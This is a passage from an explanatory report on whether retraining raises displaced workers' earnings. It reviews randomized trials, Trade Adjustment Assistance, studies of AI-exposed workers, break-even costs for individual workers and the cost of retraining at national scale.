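Comparing trainees' earnings before and after a course can overstate its effect. People often enroll when their earnings are unusually low, and some of the later recovery would have happened without training. Economists call this drop in earnings before enrollment the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978.

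A lottery deals with both difficulties. If 1,000 people apply and researchers draw 500 names for the course, the two groups should be about equally determined and equally unlucky, so a later difference in pay should come from the offer of training. Adjusting statistically for differences between groups is less reliable. As Hyman (2018) notes in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 that studies without random assignment did not reproduce the results of experiments.

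### The national experiment

The best national test of federally funded training for adults and displaced workers is Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Mathematica, a research firm working for the Department of Labor, chose 28 local areas at random and enrolled more than 35,000 job center customers, most of them in 2012. It randomly decided which services each customer could use for the next 15 months, and tracked everyone's earnings for two and a half to three years.

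| Services a customer could use | Share who took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services, help from staff and funded training | 50% |
| Basic services and help from staff | 41% |
| Basic services only, such as job listings | 34% |

Customers with access to funded training did not earn significantly more than those with access only to staff help. They earned slightly less at first, while more of them were studying, and had only caught up by the end of the three years. The training therefore cost more than it returned over that period.

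Mathematica calls this result inconclusive because so many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere that the gap in enrollment was only nine percentage points. If training raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, that gap would raise the group's average by $90, or about 2 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that the government gained little by adding its own training money to what was already available, but it is much weaker evidence that training itself is useless.

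Help from staff raised earnings. Customers who could get it earned about $7,100 more over 30 months according to survey answers, or $3,300 more over 36 months according to payroll records, than customers who could get only basic services. They received only 27 more minutes of individual help on average, so even the smaller gain is surprisingly large. Some of the gain may have come from choosing better courses, since these customers were also more likely to earn a credential.

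The people in the experiment started at a greater disadvantage than many of the 11 million workers in McKinsey's estimate. About a quarter had not worked in the previous five years, and they looked for jobs when unemployment was around 8 percent. Ruth, the administrative assistant, has a long work record and might do better. But the training had problems that would affect her too. About one in five trainees with full access quit a program before finishing, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

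### Training for one industry

Sectoral programs have much better results. They train people for one industry, such as healthcare or information technology, and work with employers there to decide what to teach. J-PAL (2022), a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports that four trials covering nine of these programs found large earnings gains in the year after training, and that the gains lasted in long-term follow-ups. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, put the gains at 12 to 34 percent.

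WorkAdvance was an attempt to reproduce earlier successes in new places. Four providers ran it, and 2,564 people joined the study between 2011 and 2013, according to *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy*. In the first three years, earnings rose in some years for participants in some of the programs. The largest gains were at Per Scholas, which trains people in New York for technology jobs and had already done well in an earlier trial.

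Project QUEST, in San Antonio, helps low-income adults through community college courses, mostly in healthcare. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott followed 410 applicants whom a lottery had assigned to either the program or a control group. In the ninth year, those assigned to the program earned about $5,000 more than the control group. This is some of the best evidence that gains from retraining can last, though it comes from one program in one city.

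Katz and colleagues found that the earnings gains from the WorkAdvance training programs came from moving participants into better-paid industries and occupations, not only from getting more of them into work. The workers in McKinsey's estimate may need the same kind of move.

Training providers test applicants' basic skills and motivation before admitting them. This reduces the number who fail or drop out and gives employers a reason to trust the people who finish. The lottery takes place among those who pass, so screening doesn't bias the comparison between trainees and controls, but it does limit who the result applies to. A trial that admits only the best-prepared quarter of applicants doesn't show how the rest would have fared.

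The courses lead to a certificate that employers across the industry recognize. An employer has little reason to pay for this training, because a rival can hire the worker as soon as the course ends. Katz and colleagues think companies probably provide too little of it for that reason, which leaves room for a public program or a charity to provide more.

**Placement.** Staff prepare trainees for interviews and introduce them to employers. A provider that a hospital trusts can vouch for an applicant who knows nobody there.

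The trials tested these features together, so they can't show how much each one contributes. A state that adopted only the certificates, the easiest feature to copy, might get little of the benefit.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Unlike either of those kinds of program, Trade Adjustment Assistance had many trainees like a machinist with 20 years at one factory. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports. Over the period Hyman studied, it paid an average of $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits while they trained.

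The Department of Labor gave each group's application to an investigator, and some investigators approved more applications than others. Two similar groups laid off from the same industry could therefore get different decisions depending on who reviewed their applications. Because the program never held a lottery, Hyman used these differences as a substitute for random assignment and followed about 300,000 workers through census earnings records.

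Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages. But their yearly advantage shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman thinks this happened because the skills went out of date. Most trainees took vocational courses shorter than a college degree, and the gains faded only in states where training was brief.

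The training was a very good deal for trainees, because the government paid for the course and part of their living costs. The country came closer to breaking even, since two years of training and benefits cost about $50,000, the same as the trainees' extra earnings. Hyman estimates a yearly return of between 0 and 9.1 percent and considers that range a lower bound, partly because some workers approved for the program never used it.

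An earlier study, from 2012, by Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica found little benefit when it compared recipients with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits. But it followed workers for only four years, and many trainees finished their courses in the slump that began in 2007, after the comparison group had found jobs. Hyman's ten years of records and stronger comparison make his result more convincing.

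The program's larger failure was missing most of the people it was meant for. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in its first six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and approvals reached nearly 700,000 in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent to below 15 percent. After another expansion in 2009, about 280,000 workers qualified in a single year. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people who had already qualified.

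Leibenluft concludes that help for workers displaced by AI should arrive quickly and without a complex approval process. Such a process would also be difficult to apply to AI. Officials could check whether a factory's customers had switched to imports, but it would be much harder to prove that a law firm stopped replacing its assistants because of AI. An assistant who couldn't find an opening there would also have no layoff to report.

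### Workers from AI-exposed jobs

The most encouraging recent study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), covers people who trained with federal money between 2012 and 2023. It matched about 108,000 periods of training with similar job seekers who got only job-search help. Trainees from occupations with high exposure to AI, such as customer service and clerical work, later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. That gain was roughly 25% less than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. AI-exposed trainees who aimed for another AI-exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 per quarter.

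In a newer version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. For Ruth, this would favor training for a job AI can't easily do over a course in using AI at a desk.

These gains are far larger than anything in the national experiment, which also compared training with job search help. Several differences could explain the gap:

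- Hyman and colleagues had no random assignment. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, but caseworkers decide who gets funding, and they may pick the people most likely to succeed.
- The 2025 version follows earnings for only three quarters after the program, too short a time to see them fade.
- The largest gains came when employers were desperate for staff. The experiment took place when jobs were scarce.

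The last difference matters most for the coming decade. If AI eliminates office jobs quickly, many people will finish the same courses at the same time, and employers will be able to choose among them. Hyman and colleagues found that training works better when jobs are plentiful, but they cite a review of more than 200 evaluations that suggests the opposite. One of them warned in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025) against telling everyone to take a training course, because the trainees in their study were mostly lower-income displaced workers.

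Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same federal system. Of the 23 million periods of participation they analyzed, only about 5 percent included any training. Among participants whose records were complete enough to tell, 45 percent returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jacobs and Canedy evaluate the whole system, in which most people get only job matching or advice, while Hyman and colleagues look at the few who trained. Jacobs and Canedy find that more than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward. They suspect that much of this gain was recovery from a low point, since trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants. They measure automation by how routine a job is, which suits older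 software better than AI.

After retraining, the trainees' most common occupation was driving heavy trucks, at 16 percent, compared with 5 percent for registered nursing. If McKinsey is right that transportation will shrink, many of these drivers will have chosen courses that led to another shrinking occupation.

### What people say stops them

*The skill gap is holding back the workforce*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes a McKinsey survey that asked 9,560 American adults what keeps them from changing jobs. Among people open to a switch, 45 percent named the need for new skills as the top obstacle. Respondents most often said they lacked the right experience, education, credentials or skills. Many also said they lacked time or didn't know where to look.

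About 42 percent of the adults surveyed were interested in learning new skills, and they most often named time and cost as obstacles. Willingness to change occupation fell with age, from nearly 60 percent among 18- to 24-year-olds. Because the survey covered adults in general, it can't show whether a 55-year-old bookkeeper would feel differently once bookkeeping openings became scarce. "Cost" could mean fees or the wages a person gives up to study, which can differ greatly.

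### The cost for one worker

A worker recovers the cost of retraining after this many years:

years to break even = (fees + wages given up) ÷ yearly raise

The table below applies this to two workers on the median pay for their occupations, $32,880 for a cashier and $47,540 for Ruth. Fees are $10,000 a year, the average under Trade Adjustment Assistance. The raises are 12 and 34 percent, the ends of the range for sectoral programs. A lasting raise stays the same every year, and a fading one shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years, much as the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

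| Worker and course | Cost | 12% raise, lasting | 12% raise, fading | 34% raise, lasting | 34% raise, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier, six months full-time | $21,440 | 5.4 years | Never | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Ruth, one year full-time | $57,540 | 10.1 years | Never | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Ruth after a layoff, one year, with fees paid | $23,770 | 4.2 years | 5.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

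The last row assumes that Ruth would have been out of work for half the year anyway, so she gives up only six months' pay. No row includes interest, taxes or unemployment benefits.

Lost wages make up more than four-fifths of the cost of Ruth's year of retraining. With a lasting 12 percent raise, she would recover the cost in about ten years, and free tuition would shorten that only to just over eight. The cost would fall much further if she had already lost her job, because she would have less pay to give up. This is probably why Hyman's trainees lost only about $10,000 in income. But people who have been laid off also start to run out of savings.

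A degree would be much harder to justify. Four years of full-time study would cost Ruth about $230,000 in fees and lost pay, and a lasting 34 percent raise would take 14 years to cover that, though a degree might bring a bigger raise. Studying in the evenings would let her keep her salary and reduce the cost to $40,000. But at half speed she would take eight years to graduate, close to the end of the period McKinsey's forecast covers.

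These numbers support Catlin and Kutcher's claim that a worker can rationally turn down a route that pays off. A cashier with a lasting 34 percent raise would earn about $112,000 more over ten years, at a cost of $21,440. But she would first have to find $5,000 for the course and live for six months without pay, and a bank is unlikely to lend her the money based on a raise she hasn't received yet.

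A worker who retrains can't count on getting the average raise, because trials average the results of everyone offered a place, including people who dropped out or never found a job in the new field. An average gain of 12 percent could mean that four people in ten earn 30 percent more and the other six gain nothing. Someone with $50,000 in savings might take that chance, but it would be reckless for a parent with $500.

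But Catlin and Kutcher describe a route that pays off "handsomely," and some routes don't. If the raise is 12 percent and fades, neither the cashier nor Ruth should pay for the course herself, however much she has saved. The subsidies and tax breaks that Catlin and Kutcher propose could solve the cashier's cash problem if the course is good, but would draw her into a bad investment if it is poor. They also suggest that colleges publish what their graduates earn, which would help her tell good courses from poor ones. Jacobs and Canedy note that people with federal training vouchers can choose from more than 75,000 programs but have no comparable performance data.

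### Retraining by the million

About 9.5 million of the 11 million lack a direct pathway. If all of them retrained over ten years, the country would have to train 950,000 more people a year. The main federal programs for adults and displaced workers now give out about 200,000 training vouchers a year at a cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. The need would be smaller than 950,000, since some workers will retire and some winding pathways involve a pay cut instead of a long course. Even half of 950,000 would be more than twice the number of vouchers given out now.

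Vouchers of $2,500 are small compared with the losses they are meant to offset. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Chicago Fed in 2005, argued that federal budgets were too small to make up for much of displaced workers' long-term losses. A year of training and benefits at Trade Adjustment Assistance rates costs $25,000 per person. For 950,000 people, that would be about $24 billion a year, nearly as much as the $25 billion the government spends on Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income college students.

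Good programs might be harder to find than the money to pay for them. The sectoral trials tested small organizations with experienced staff and years of contact with local employers. WorkAdvance had mixed early results with only four providers, so a program with 400 would probably include many weak ones. Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among apprentices, who earn a wage while they learn, which avoids most of the cost in the table above. But apprenticeships make up only about 2 percent of federally funded training, and each one needs an employer willing to take on a beginner.

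A trial also can't measure how a program affects people outside it. If a program places 50 trainees in technology jobs in a city with 1,000 openings, nobody notices the 50 other applicants who would otherwise have been hired. With 5,000 trainees, there would obviously be too few openings, and wages in those jobs might fall. The risk to other workers is smallest where employers already can't fill their vacancies, as in nursing, because each extra nurse lets a hospital treat more patients.
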